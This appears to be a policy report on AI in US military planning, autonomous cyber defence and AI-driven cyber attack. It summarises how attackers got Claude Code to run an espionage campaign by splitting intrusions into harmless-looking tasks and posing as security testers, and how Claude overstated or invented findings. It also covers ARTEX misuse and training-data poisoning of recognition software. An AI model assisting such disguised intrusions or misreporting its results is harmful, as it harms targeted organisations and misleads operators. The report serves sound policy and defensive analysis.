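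Another DASH round followed in July, with a Space Force member leading a mixed crew. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that the teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to produce courses of action quickly. This time the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, so a plan could break the rules a few minutes after the software wrote it. They published no speed or accuracy figures. Ohlund said in the same article that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Those will be harder to score, because judges can easily fail a plan that leaves aircraft without fuel but may disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a ship.

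### The time it takes to check a plan

Claude expects people to keep checking the software's plans "for the foreseeable future". How much work this takes depends on how often the plans are wrong. If each plan has a 0.97 probability of being viable, and mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten plans in a set are viable is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. At 0.70, it is 0.70¹⁰, or about 3 percent. A commander needs only one good plan, and a set of ten will almost certainly contain one in either case, but it is difficult to know which one it is.

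Mistakes may not be independent either. If the software ignores clouds, it may choose an infrared weapon in every plan. In the extreme case, where all ten plans share any fault, a tool that is right 70 percent of the time will give the commander ten useless plans 30 percent of the time, and generating more plans will not reduce that risk.

Checking can use up the time that planning software saves. In Claude's figures for DASH-2, people took 16 minutes to write three plans, and the software took eight seconds to write ten. Suppose the 16 minutes include any checking that people did, and a battle manager needs two minutes to check each of the software's plans. Checking all ten would then take 20 minutes, longer than people spent on their three.

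| What the battle manager does | Average time | Compared with 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first plan without checking it | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| Checks plans until one passes, if 97% are viable | 2 minutes 12 seconds | 7 times faster |
| Checks plans until one passes, if 70% are viable | 3 minutes | 5 times faster |
| Checks all ten plans | 20 minutes 8 seconds | Slower |

When a person has to check the plans, faster software hardly helps. If it wrote the ten plans in a millisecond instead of eight seconds, a battle manager with the better tool would still need more than two minutes. More plans don't help much either. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 answers in an hour, and at two minutes each, one person would need 200 hours to check 6,000 of them. The ranking of the plans matters far more than their number, because the battle manager will probably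 look at only the first few.

Human checkers will miss some mistakes, and Claude said that the mistakes in DASH-2 were subtle. If a battle manager catches four out of five bad plans, about 8 percent of the plans that pass will be bad when the software is right 70 percent of the time, and about 0.6 percent when it is right 97 percent of the time. People may also check the more accurate software less carefully, a problem known as automation bias.

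Software could do some of the checking. Simple rules could take a fraction of a second to reject any plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud or leaves an aircraft without enough fuel. Battle managers could then spend their two minutes on questions that are harder to write as rules, such as whether the plan still serves the commander's purpose. But rules catch only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and they need correct data. If the weather report wrongly shows clear sky, a plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud will pass.

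## Cyber defence that acts without an operator

An intruder in a military network can ruin an air plan by, for example, changing a weather report or the recorded position of a tanker. The intruder may need only minutes to move from one computer to the next. Werner Dahm therefore expected network defence to need more autonomy than almost anything else the US Air Force did. In the service's Technology Horizons, he forecast systems that would make "wide-ranging autonomous decisions at cyber speeds" and react far faster than people could.

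The argument from speed is stronger here than in air combat, because nothing heavy has to move. Software can block a connection in milliseconds.

### From keeping intruders out to cyber resilience

Dahm thought that trying to keep intruders out had failed. Defenders were putting in far more effort than attackers, who routinely got in anyway. He wanted research to move towards cyber resilience, a network's ability to keep a mission going after an intruder has got in. For example, if someone takes over the server that sends orders to squadrons, a resilient network sends the orders another way.

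Dahm proposed two main approaches. One was a network whose layout changes so often that an intruder cannot use what they learn about it. The other was software that works out which computers each mission depends on and responds to an attack in the way that best protects those missions. He admitted that tools for mapping these dependencies were still at an early stage.

The first of his four grand challenges was to demonstrate such a network by 2015. Engineers would build a large, open network that could tolerate intruders without help from its operators. The US Air Force would then invite anyone in the world to attack it over an extended period. Attackers would try to plant malicious software, corrupt or steal data, or overload the network. Any other change they could prove would also count.

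This would have been an unusually fair test, because the designers could not choose their opponents. There is no public evidence that it took place. In 2017 the Air Force invited vetted hackers to look for flaws in its public websites, but those were ordinary websites, and people fixed the flaws afterwards.

### What Cyber Vision 2025 expected

This table combines the goals that Mark Maybury's team set for automated defence in the two public versions of the US Air Force's Cyber Vision 2025.

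| Fiscal years | Noticing and deciding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | Automatic responses to reliable signs of an intruder, and partly automated maps of what each mission needs | Spreading work over many computers, so that losing some does not stop it |
| 2016–20 | Automatic sorting of urgent problems, combined with human decisions | Finding the moment when an intruder got in, and returning to an earlier safe state by hand |
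| 2021–25 | Automatic detection of compromised systems, and autonomous protection of missions | Dynamic return to a safe state, and networks that reconfigure and heal themselves |

The order is sensible because software would first act only on the clearest evidence, and people would do the riskier repairs until engineers had learned to automate them. Maybury's team expected that, even in the later periods, software would carry out a first level of repair and then hand over to an operator.

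The growing volume of malware was part of the reason for automation. In *Air Force Cyber Vision 2025* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012), Maybury and Michael Donley, then the civilian head of the Air Force, expected the number of malware signatures (patterns that identify known malicious programs) to grow from under 3 million to over 200 million by 2025. They wanted systems that would detect an intrusion, repair the damage and respond in real time, with people "on-the-loop".

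If a cyber defence system responded within milliseconds, people could not intervene before it acted. But they could reverse many of its actions afterwards, which is an advantage over firing a missile. Whether that is enough depends on how long the reversal takes and what happens in the meantime.

### What an autonomous defender does

Suppose an intruder sends a malicious program to a computer in an air base's supply office. An autonomous defender would go through five steps:

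1. **Detect.** The computer normally contacts about a dozen others a day, and it has just tried to contact 300 in a minute. No known signature matches, but the behaviour is odd enough to raise an alarm.
2. **Diagnose.** The defender traces the traffic to one program, finds that it arrived on Monday at 9 am, and checks which other computers it has reached.
3. **Isolate.** It cuts the computer off from the network, or blocks everything except the few connections that the supply office cannot do without.
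4. **Repair.** It deletes the program and fixes the flaw that let it in. If it only deletes the program, the intruder can return the same way.
5. **Restore.** It reloads clean software and data, checks that they work, and reconnects the computer.

Diagnosis matters most for the last step, the return to a safe state. If the defender detects the program on Thursday, reloading Wednesday's backup brings the intruder back, while reloading the backup from early Monday removes the intruder but loses three days of supply records. Maybury's team therefore wanted to identify the moment of compromise before automating that step.

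The steps also differ in how much harm a mistake does. A mistaken diagnosis wastes computing time, while a mistaken isolation can stop someone's work and a mistaken restoration can destroy it.

### Networks that keep changing

A defender can also hinder intruders it has not noticed. In a moving-target defence, the network keeps changing the details that an attacker needs, such as each computer's address or the physical machine that runs each program. Dahm imagined these changes happening perhaps hundreds of times a second, in a pseudorandom order that authorised machines can follow but that looks random to outsiders. An intruder would have only a few milliseconds to use what they had learned.

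Changing a server's address helps less than it might seem to if the attacker only has to find the server. If a server can use any of 65,536 addresses and never moves, an attacker who checks 1,000 addresses a second finds it in about 33 seconds on average. If the server jumps to a random address every second, the search takes about 66 seconds on average, which is only twice as long.

Jumping helps more if the attacker needs time after finding the server. If breaking in takes ten seconds, a jump every second will interrupt the attempt, but a jump every minute usually won't. Jumping 200 times a second would interrupt it no better than jumping once a second. The US Air Force's Cyber Vision 2025, by Maybury's team, also advises matching the rate of change to the attacker's timetable, and warns that some moving-target defences provide "surprisingly little value when analyzed".

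Changes also slow the network down. If each one interrupts traffic for two milliseconds, one change a second blocks traffic 0.2 percent of the time. At 200 changes a second this rises to 40 percent, and at 500 no traffic gets through. Engineers can reduce the interruptions by keeping the old address working briefly while the new one takes over, but that also gives the intruder more time.

The technique also doesn't stop an intruder who controls an authorised computer, since that computer must receive the server's new location. If a military network suddenly changes its configuration during a crisis, a rival might take this as preparation for an attack.

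### DARPA's two contests

The best public evidence on automated repair comes from two contests run by DARPA. In the August 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems, including the winner, Mayhem, attacked each other's programs and defended their own without human help.

Mayhem and its rivals relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that would lead the program to a particular instruction. Both techniques find some kinds of flaw well, but the systems followed rigid procedures that specialists had built for the purpose.

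The contest programs were also much simpler than real ones. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won DARPA's second contest, describes the first as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. But the rule that patching a program took its service offline for a round was realistic. It meant that a system could lose more by repairing a flaw that nobody was attacking than by leaving it alone.

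The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, added large language models and used real open-source software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked on 53 tasks for about 143 hours without human involvement, and 48 of the tasks counted towards the score. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly new ones modelled on past mistakes, so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

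| Result, all seven teams together | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, previously unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost of a successful task | About $152 |

The counts come from *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA described the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams had found, but 43 out of 54 is 80 percent. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave lower rates, 77 and 61 percent, because it used a total of 70 planted flaws.

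At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent, so progress was fast. The final is more than a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then. But the table pools the work of seven systems, so an air base that installed only one would find and patch fewer flaws. The systems produced no patches for real flaws in software written in C, a language common in the small computers inside vehicles and machines.

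The contest mostly tested how well systems could repair flaws before an attack. The systems read source code and looked for flaws, but did not have to spot an intruder or keep a service running under attack. Although a 45-minute patch is very quick for a flaw that might otherwise stay open for months, it is very slow for an attack already in progress.

Its scoring also lightly penalised mistakes that would be unacceptable on a live network. Zhang and colleagues report that a system lost only about 6 percent of its points on a task if half of its submissions were wrong. That is reasonable when a programmer will review each patch before using it, but operators would soon switch off an automated defender that isolated the wrong computer half the time.

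Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven finalists' systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted the winner, Atlantis, to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists, working for bonus payments, had found 83 flaws in more than 30 pieces of software by March 2026.

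### Agents trained to defend a network

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-known dogfighting programs, to train agents to deal with intruders already inside a network. The agent monitors a simulated network, chooses actions such as removing a program or restoring a computer, and loses points when the attacker does damage.

Much of this work has military backing. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) builds on defence-funded research into military platforms that defend and recover by themselves. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have also supported public contests called CAGE. The contest networks are small. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the second contest's network had 13 computers, and the agent received four bits of information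 about each. The fourth contest, in 2024, was more realistic and used five agents, each defending part of a larger network.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines the two defenders from the fourth contest that other researchers most often use for comparison. One, KEEP, restored about 77 computers per simulated episode. Only 45.6 percent of those computers had an intruder, so KEEP wiped about 42 healthy ones per episode. This was still much better than chance, because only about 19 percent of the computers it could restore had intruders. The other defender, H-MARL Expert, was considerably more accurate.

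The simulator deducts one point for each restoration, however important the computer is. An agent trained with that penalty will wipe healthy computers whenever this seems likely to save more than a point elsewhere. On a real base, a restoration might mean losing a few minutes of someone's email or a squadron's orders for the day, and an agent can't learn the difference unless its training includes it.

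Both agents also lost about six times as many points when Rice and colleagues replaced the usual attacker, which spends much of its time exploring the network, with one that moved faster and concentrated on doing damage. Training against several attackers may help. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent trained against two attackers did slightly better against one of them than an agent trained against that one alone. But a real opponent can study the defender and choose a method that the defender was not trained against.

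Rice and colleagues wrote a simple program with exact information about which computers the intruder held, and used it to order the agents to restore them. If an agent was busy, the simulator discarded the order without reporting an error. Only 60.5 percent of orders to KEEP and 35.8 percent of orders to H-MARL took effect. When the program waited until the agent was free, about 99 percent did. This fault is specific to one simulator, but real systems could have a similar one, so anyone supervising such agents needs to know whether each order was carried out.

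Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in real use that had learned its responses this way. But many organisations already respond to attacks automatically with playbooks, fixed scripts that isolate or reload a computer when they detect a known sign of attack. These scripts are less flexible than a trained agent, but an engineer can read them and see when they will act.

### The 16th Air Force's plan

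The 16th Air Force runs and defends the Air Force's networks. In August 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, presented a plan for defending them against attacks run by AI. He said such attacks could now do in minutes or seconds what once took months or years. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," he said, according to Guzman in *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*.

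Air Forces Cyber's defensive plan has four parts. The first is to harden networks and watch them around the clock. The second is to give priority to the most important ones. Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive 'campaign plan'* lists these as nuclear command links, global logistics and critical infrastructure. The third is to make attacks harder and riskier by confusing attackers, wasting their time or striking back. The fourth is to redesign the networks themselves.

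Hensley emphasises speed, but the published plan leaves much of the response to people. Airmen in operations centres monitor the networks, and specialist teams deal with incidents. The Air Force may use more automation than it discloses, but the plan describes nothing like the self-healing networks that Maybury's team hoped for by 2025.

Redesigning the network may be the best defence against a fast attacker, because it does not depend on a fast decision. A "zero trust" network checks that every request comes from an authorised user and device, even if the request comes from inside. Microsegmentation divides the network into small sections and controls the traffic between them. An intruder on one computer in an open network of 1,000 can try to reach the other 999, but can directly reach only 19 if the network is divided into sections of 20. These barriers are in place before an attack begins,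 and they work equally well against a person and an AI agent, provided that neither has stolen the right credentials.

The US Army has announced more ambitious plans for automation. Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, wrote that Army Cyber Command expects to have semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033, and that a prototype monitoring system called Panoptic Junction had detected 87 percent of malicious activity. That figure is little help in judging whether the system could safely act by itself, because Roman did not report how often it flagged harmless activity.

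### When the defender does the damage

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. In a network that records a million events a day, ten of them attacks, a detector might catch all ten and wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of the harmless events. It would still raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 1,000, or 99 percent, would be false.

If a fraction *p* of events are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of attacks and *f* of harmless events, the share of alarms that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *d* is already at its maximum, so engineers could make half the alarms real only by cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

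A second check can reduce false alarms. If another sensor confirms nine of the ten attacks but only 1 percent of the false alarms, the defender is left with nine real alarms and ten false ones. However, the check misses one attack and adds some delay. The gain depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. A routine software update that makes hundreds of computers behave oddly at once might trigger a false alarm from both.

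People could check every alarm instead, but at ten minutes each, 1,010 alarms would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Meanwhile the real attacks would be waiting in the queue. Automatic action is therefore tempting, and whether it does more good than harm depends mainly on how cheaply someone can undo it. These times are invented:

| Automatic action | Time lost to one false alarm | Time lost to 1,000 |
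|---|---|---|
| Make the user log in again | 20 seconds | 6 hours |
| Block one connection briefly | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Cut the computer off until someone checks it | 30 minutes | 500 hours |
| Erase the computer and reload it | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |

If stopping an attack saves 20 hours of work, stopping all ten saves 200 hours, and the break-even point is 12 minutes per false alarm. The first two actions are then worth taking automatically and the last two are not. This overstates the value of the milder actions, which will not stop every attack. For example, an intruder who has stolen a password can log in again. A sensible defender might start with a mild action, look for more evidence, and ask a person before doing anything slow to reverse.

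A well-known failure shows how much it matters whether an action can be undone easily. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the computers could not restart properly, and people had to repair them by hand. The effect was much the same as if an automatic defender had mistaken the computers for infected machines and isolated them all at once.

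Average hours also don't show the worst cases. Most computers on a base can go offline for half an hour without much harm. But if one is directing a tanker to a fighter that is ten minutes short of fuel, a half-hour outage could lead to the loss of the fighter. As Dahm and Maybury both recognised, the defender needs to know which computers the current mission depends on, and these can change with each day's orders. Commanders could require approval before the software isolates those computers, but an intruder would then be safest hiding on them.

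An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose. Someone who knows what the defensive software looks for could make a healthy server appear infected so that the software shuts it down. Engineers can limit the damage by capping the number of computers the software may isolate in an hour, but the attacker could then use up the limit with decoys before starting the real attack.

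## Autonomous cyber attack

Attackers can automate too. In its 2050 report, the Department of the Air Force forecast that AI will probably dominate cyber and electronic warfare and make crucial decisions there "with no possibility of human intervention". Electronic warfare uses radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's radars and radios.

The forecast doesn't specify which decisions count as crucial. It could mean that software only chooses each move within an operation that a commander starts, or that software also chooses whom to attack and when. The report's argument from speed supports only the first reading. If a radar changes frequency 1,000 times a second, a jammer has a millisecond to follow each change, so software must choose the frequency. But a person can decide an hour earlier whether to jam that radar.

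Frank Kendall, who wrote the report, did not claim to know where to draw this line. He expected "the human-machine interface and how the decision making takes place" to be the hardest problem, according to DefenseScoop's *SECAF Kendall, looking out to 2050, predicts war winners will be combatants*.

### Fast and slow parts of a cyber operation

Only some parts of a cyber operation happen at machine speed. These are rough ranges for an attack meant to damage equipment:

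| Part of the operation | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim and getting legal approval | Days to months | Commanders, lawyers and intelligence agencies have to agree |
| Learning how the equipment works | Weeks to years | The attackers may need a copy to practise on |
| Gaining access | Minutes to months | How well the owner protects the network |
| Choosing moves inside the network | Milliseconds to hours | How quickly the defence responds |
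| Finding out whether it worked | Minutes to months | What the attackers can observe |

Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, took years to prepare because its developers needed detailed knowledge of the machinery. Faster decisions inside the network would have saved them very little time. Speed matters more once a defender responds. If automated defences isolate a computer two seconds after an intruder's program arrives, the program must move elsewhere within those two seconds, which is too fast for a person to direct it.

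AI is also shortening some of the slow parts. The CyberWire reported in September 2026 that researchers at the security company Calif had used AI models to build a self-spreading attack on the messaging app WeChat in little more than a week. But anyone can install WeChat and study it, which isn't true of the computers in a foreign air-defence radar.

A US government advisory in August 2026 described AI-generated tools aimed at industrial systems. According to The Record, the agencies thought the intruders were probably exploring these systems to prepare for later disruption. This preparation can still take a long time, even if AI writes the tools quickly.

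### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

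Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets. They also approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of data to take. No person was in the loop for the thousands of smaller decisions in between, which came several times a second at busy times.

Human approval did not slow the attackers much. In one example from Anthropic, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. Removing the person would have cut the total time by at most about 14 percent in either example.

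The number of targets puts more pressure on the reviewer than the AI's speed does. If one operator spent ten minutes on each of 30 targets, a single round of reviews would take five hours, longer than the AI needed for its part of the break-in. The attackers could add operators, check less carefully or let the software approve more of its own work.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Models have improved a lot since then, so these failures are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by late 2026.

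Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people take such attacks seriously, but it also had to admit that its own model had carried out the attacks. Anthropic disrupted the campaign by banning the accounts. A supplier could not do this to a state that ran a model on its own computers.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In July, a developer had released ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents search for weaknesses in a network and try to exploit them. The developer intended it for security teams testing their own systems. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and can then watch its progress and step in (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). An operator who does so is on the loop, but a criminal can choose not to watch.

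On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. Some took under three hours to go from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and attackers most often connected it to Chinese models, which were cheap and did not visibly resist work presented as security testing. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies continued to circulate.

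The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December about AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. The Hindustan Times article *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reported that the attacks had only limited human involvement.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some organisations lost services, and intruders gained access to the systems of others, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

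In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would probably affect cyber attacks most by helping attackers find and exploit software flaws. The autumn's attacks were simpler than the kind it forecast. The agency now expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

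ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents as 80 for the year to 31 August. The autumn rise began just after that period, so the NCSC's annual figures don't show how large it was.

Much of the public evidence concerns espionage and crime. The table draws partly on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026):

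| Case | Attackers | Type | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | APT28, a Russian military intelligence group | Military | Malware that asked an AI model to write its commands |
| Campaign found by Anthropic, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Espionage | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Storm-0940, aligned with China | Probably espionage | At least 162 customer environments compromised |
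| South Korean banks, 2026 | A Chinese-speaking attacker | Criminal | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| More than 90 organisations, 2026 | South Korean gang, seven suspects arrested | Criminal | About 8.2 million records stolen |

The case with the clearest military link, LameHug, was the least autonomous. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American research organisation, said people had scripted all the control and left the model only low-level tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025). He expected later attacks to give AI more of the decisions, so that human attention would no longer limit their scale. The campaigns of 2026 moved in that direction, but none of these cases shows armed forces letting AI choose whom to attack, or an AI-run attack on a weapon in combat.

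Some accounts also make the attacks sound more successful than they were. Infosecurity Magazine described the ConnectWise attack as enabling access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But the FBI's statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026), refers to "attempted authentication", meaning attempts to sign in. The 162 known compromises are about 7 percent of 2,250.

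Reports on another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, differ even more. iAfrica reported at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The two outlets may have counted different things.

A low success rate matters less when each attempt costs little. The Vanguard USA reported that Amazon found one ARTEX operation that stole keys to paid AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

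### How an attacker could mislead an autonomous aircraft

An autonomous aircraft depends on software to fly and to interpret its surroundings, so an attacker can change its behaviour by changing the data the software receives. The Department of the Air Force expects to spread military capabilities across many networked systems by 2050, and expects opponents to respond by developing weapons against those networks.

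A false satellite signal can mislead an aircraft without anyone breaking into its computers. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin made a small helicopter drone descend by sending signals that made its navigation system register a climb. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake. An aircraft can also check its satellite position against an inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's movements.

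But inertial systems drift. If one drifts by up to 1.5 kilometres an hour, a false signal that shifts the satellite position by one kilometre over an hour may look like normal drift. A sudden one-kilometre jump would stand out immediately. Terrain images can provide another check, although an opponent may also try to deceive cameras with camouflage or radars with decoys.

An attacker can plant a fault in recognition software long before take-off by corrupting its training data. For example, an attacker could add 100 pictures of missile launchers with a white stripe, labelled as lorries, to a set of 100,000 images. The software might learn to ignore any launcher with that stripe, yet do well in tests that contain no striped launchers. Researchers at New York University demonstrated such an attack in 2017 by training software to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a small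 sticker on them.

One such fault could affect a whole fleet. If each of 1,000 aircraft had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about ten would fail. If they all ran the same corrupted software, the same stripe could mislead all 1,000. The US Air Force's common interface for its uncrewed jets could reduce this risk by letting different aircraft run software from different companies, but only if those companies did not train it on the same bad data.

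Forging commands is much harder than blocking them by jamming, because a secure link attaches a code to each message that only someone with a secret key can calculate. If the code has 128 bits, a random guess has about one chance in 340 trillion trillion trillion of being right. An attacker would have a better chance of getting false orders accepted by stealing the key or taking over a computer that already holds it, such as one in the ground station or the fighter controlling the drones.

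This protection also depends on the cryptography being sound. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses put any military link at risk.

### More autonomy, fewer chances to notice

An aircraft that can decide for itself depends less on its communications link, so jamming does less harm. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U attack drone as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link, according to Just Security. If a drone accepts no orders, an opponent can't send it false ones, but its operators can't call it back.

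The aircraft's operators also know less about where it is. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres between position reports if it reports every minute, and 900 kilometres if it reports every hour. With hourly reports, an attacker who has diverted the aircraft has much longer before anyone notices.

Limits set before take-off help, but some depend on data that an attacker may have falsified. For example, an aircraft that receives false position data might leave its permitted area while its software still locates it inside. A time limit is harder to defeat if the aircraft uses its own clock instead of a satellite signal.

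In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense repeats its principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Doing so with an aircraft in flight requires either a working communications link or an onboard monitor that can detect the problem.

A more cautious design would keep a simple link for orders that reduce the aircraft's authority, such as "stop" or "go home", and require much stronger proof that an order to attack is genuine. Someone who forged "go home" could still spoil the mission but could not use the link to redirect the weapons. The aircraft could also send brief reports at irregular times, at the risk of revealing its position.

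Aircraft in a group could compare their readings too. If four fly together and one calculates its own position as two kilometres from where the others detect it, that aircraft can stop its attack. This check won't catch a fault they all share, and if the others are compromised, their false readings could make an unaffected aircraft abandon its mission.

### Attacks that reach the wrong victim

Unlike a missile, a program that copies itself can keep attacking after its operators have achieved their aim. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that spread around the world within hours. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk and many other businesses, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya did not need AI to spread because it followed rules its programmers had written in advance.

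Calif's WeChat attack could have taken over an account through a call from a compromised contact, even if nobody answered, and then targeted the new victim's contacts. Tencent, which runs WeChat, fixed the flaw. If every compromised account in such an attack took over ten new ones each minute, an attack that began with one account would control more than a million after six minutes. If a commander took five minutes to order a halt, more than 100,000 accounts would already be compromised.

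Designers can restrict a cyber attack to certain computers or give it an expiry date. Stuxnet spread to many computers outside its target but was built to damage only machinery with a particular configuration. An AI agent that finds its own route is harder to confine. ARTEX can map the connections between organisations and enter a well-protected network through a weaker supplier. A military agent instructed to reach an air base's network might therefore break into a civilian company that supplies both the base and a hospital, unless its operators had forbidden that route.

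Automatic retaliation adds the risk of blaming the wrong party. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so software could correctly identify the machine that sent an attack and still retaliate against its innocent owner. Shared tools also make attribution harder, because both criminals and state-linked groups use ARTEX.

Hindustan Times reported that American officials suspected hackers affiliated with China had used it in recent intrusions into government systems, including an unclassified CIA system. US agencies had not publicly confirmed this, and China denied it. If software identified the attacker correctly 90 percent of the time and retaliated after each of 20 intrusions, it would hit the wrong party about twice. Between rival states, even one such mistake could start an exchange of attacks.

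### The cyber exclusion in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of a missile that chooses its own targets, unless an exception applies, but not of a cyber weapon that does the same, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had a similar exclusion, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out the exclusion when the current wording appeared.

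The 2023 text is the latest public version. The White House ordered an update due in September, but there was no public sign of it by early December. The Pentagon could have revised the rules without publishing them. The paragraph ordering the update does not mention cyberspace.

The exclusion covers cyber weapons but not the computers inside aircraft, so designers must still protect autonomous weapons from tampering, false inputs and outside control. The directive treats electronic warfare differently. An autonomous jammer can skip senior review, but the other rules still apply to it. The boundary between cyber and electronic warfare could be hard to draw if, for example, an aircraft used a radio signal to put malicious code into an enemy radar.

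Supporters of the exclusion can argue that the directive's rules, written mainly to prevent unintended attacks by physical weapons, fit cyber operations badly. Many cyber operations only collect information. Ordinary defensive software selects suspicious programs and deletes them, and having the Pentagon's most senior officials review every such tool would make little sense. A cyber weapon may also stop working as soon as its target installs an update, so a long review could make it useless.

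Cyber attacks are also subject to the law of war, and the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), issued in July, sets procedures for evaluating cyber weapons. But tests address how a weapon behaves. Someone still has to decide how much authority it should have, which is what the senior review of autonomous weapons is meant to do.

The exclusion is hardest to defend when code can cause physical harm. The directive gives missiles more scrutiny because of how they do damage, but a program could kill people too, by making an aircraft crash or cutting off a hospital's power. A self-spreading program may also reach far more places than a missile.

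Dividing the rules by type of weapon also leaves gaps when systems work together. Just Security argued that future autonomy may lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon. For example, a cyber agent might break into an enemy network, locate a commander and add the location to a list of proposed targets. An operator then selects that location for a semi-autonomous missile. The missile needs no senior review because a person chose its target, and the agent needs none because it is a cyber capability, even though a mistake by the agent could send the missile to the wrong building.

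A narrower exclusion would deal with most of these objections. It could still exempt espionage and the defence of the Pentagon's own networks, but require review for autonomous cyber weapons that can spread by themselves or are meant to cause physical damage. Officials could approve a type of weapon and its limits in advance, so that each operation would not need a new review. However, the same access can be used for both spying and sabotage, so a change of purpose would have to trigger a review even if the code stayed the same.

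## Testing and certifying autonomous systems

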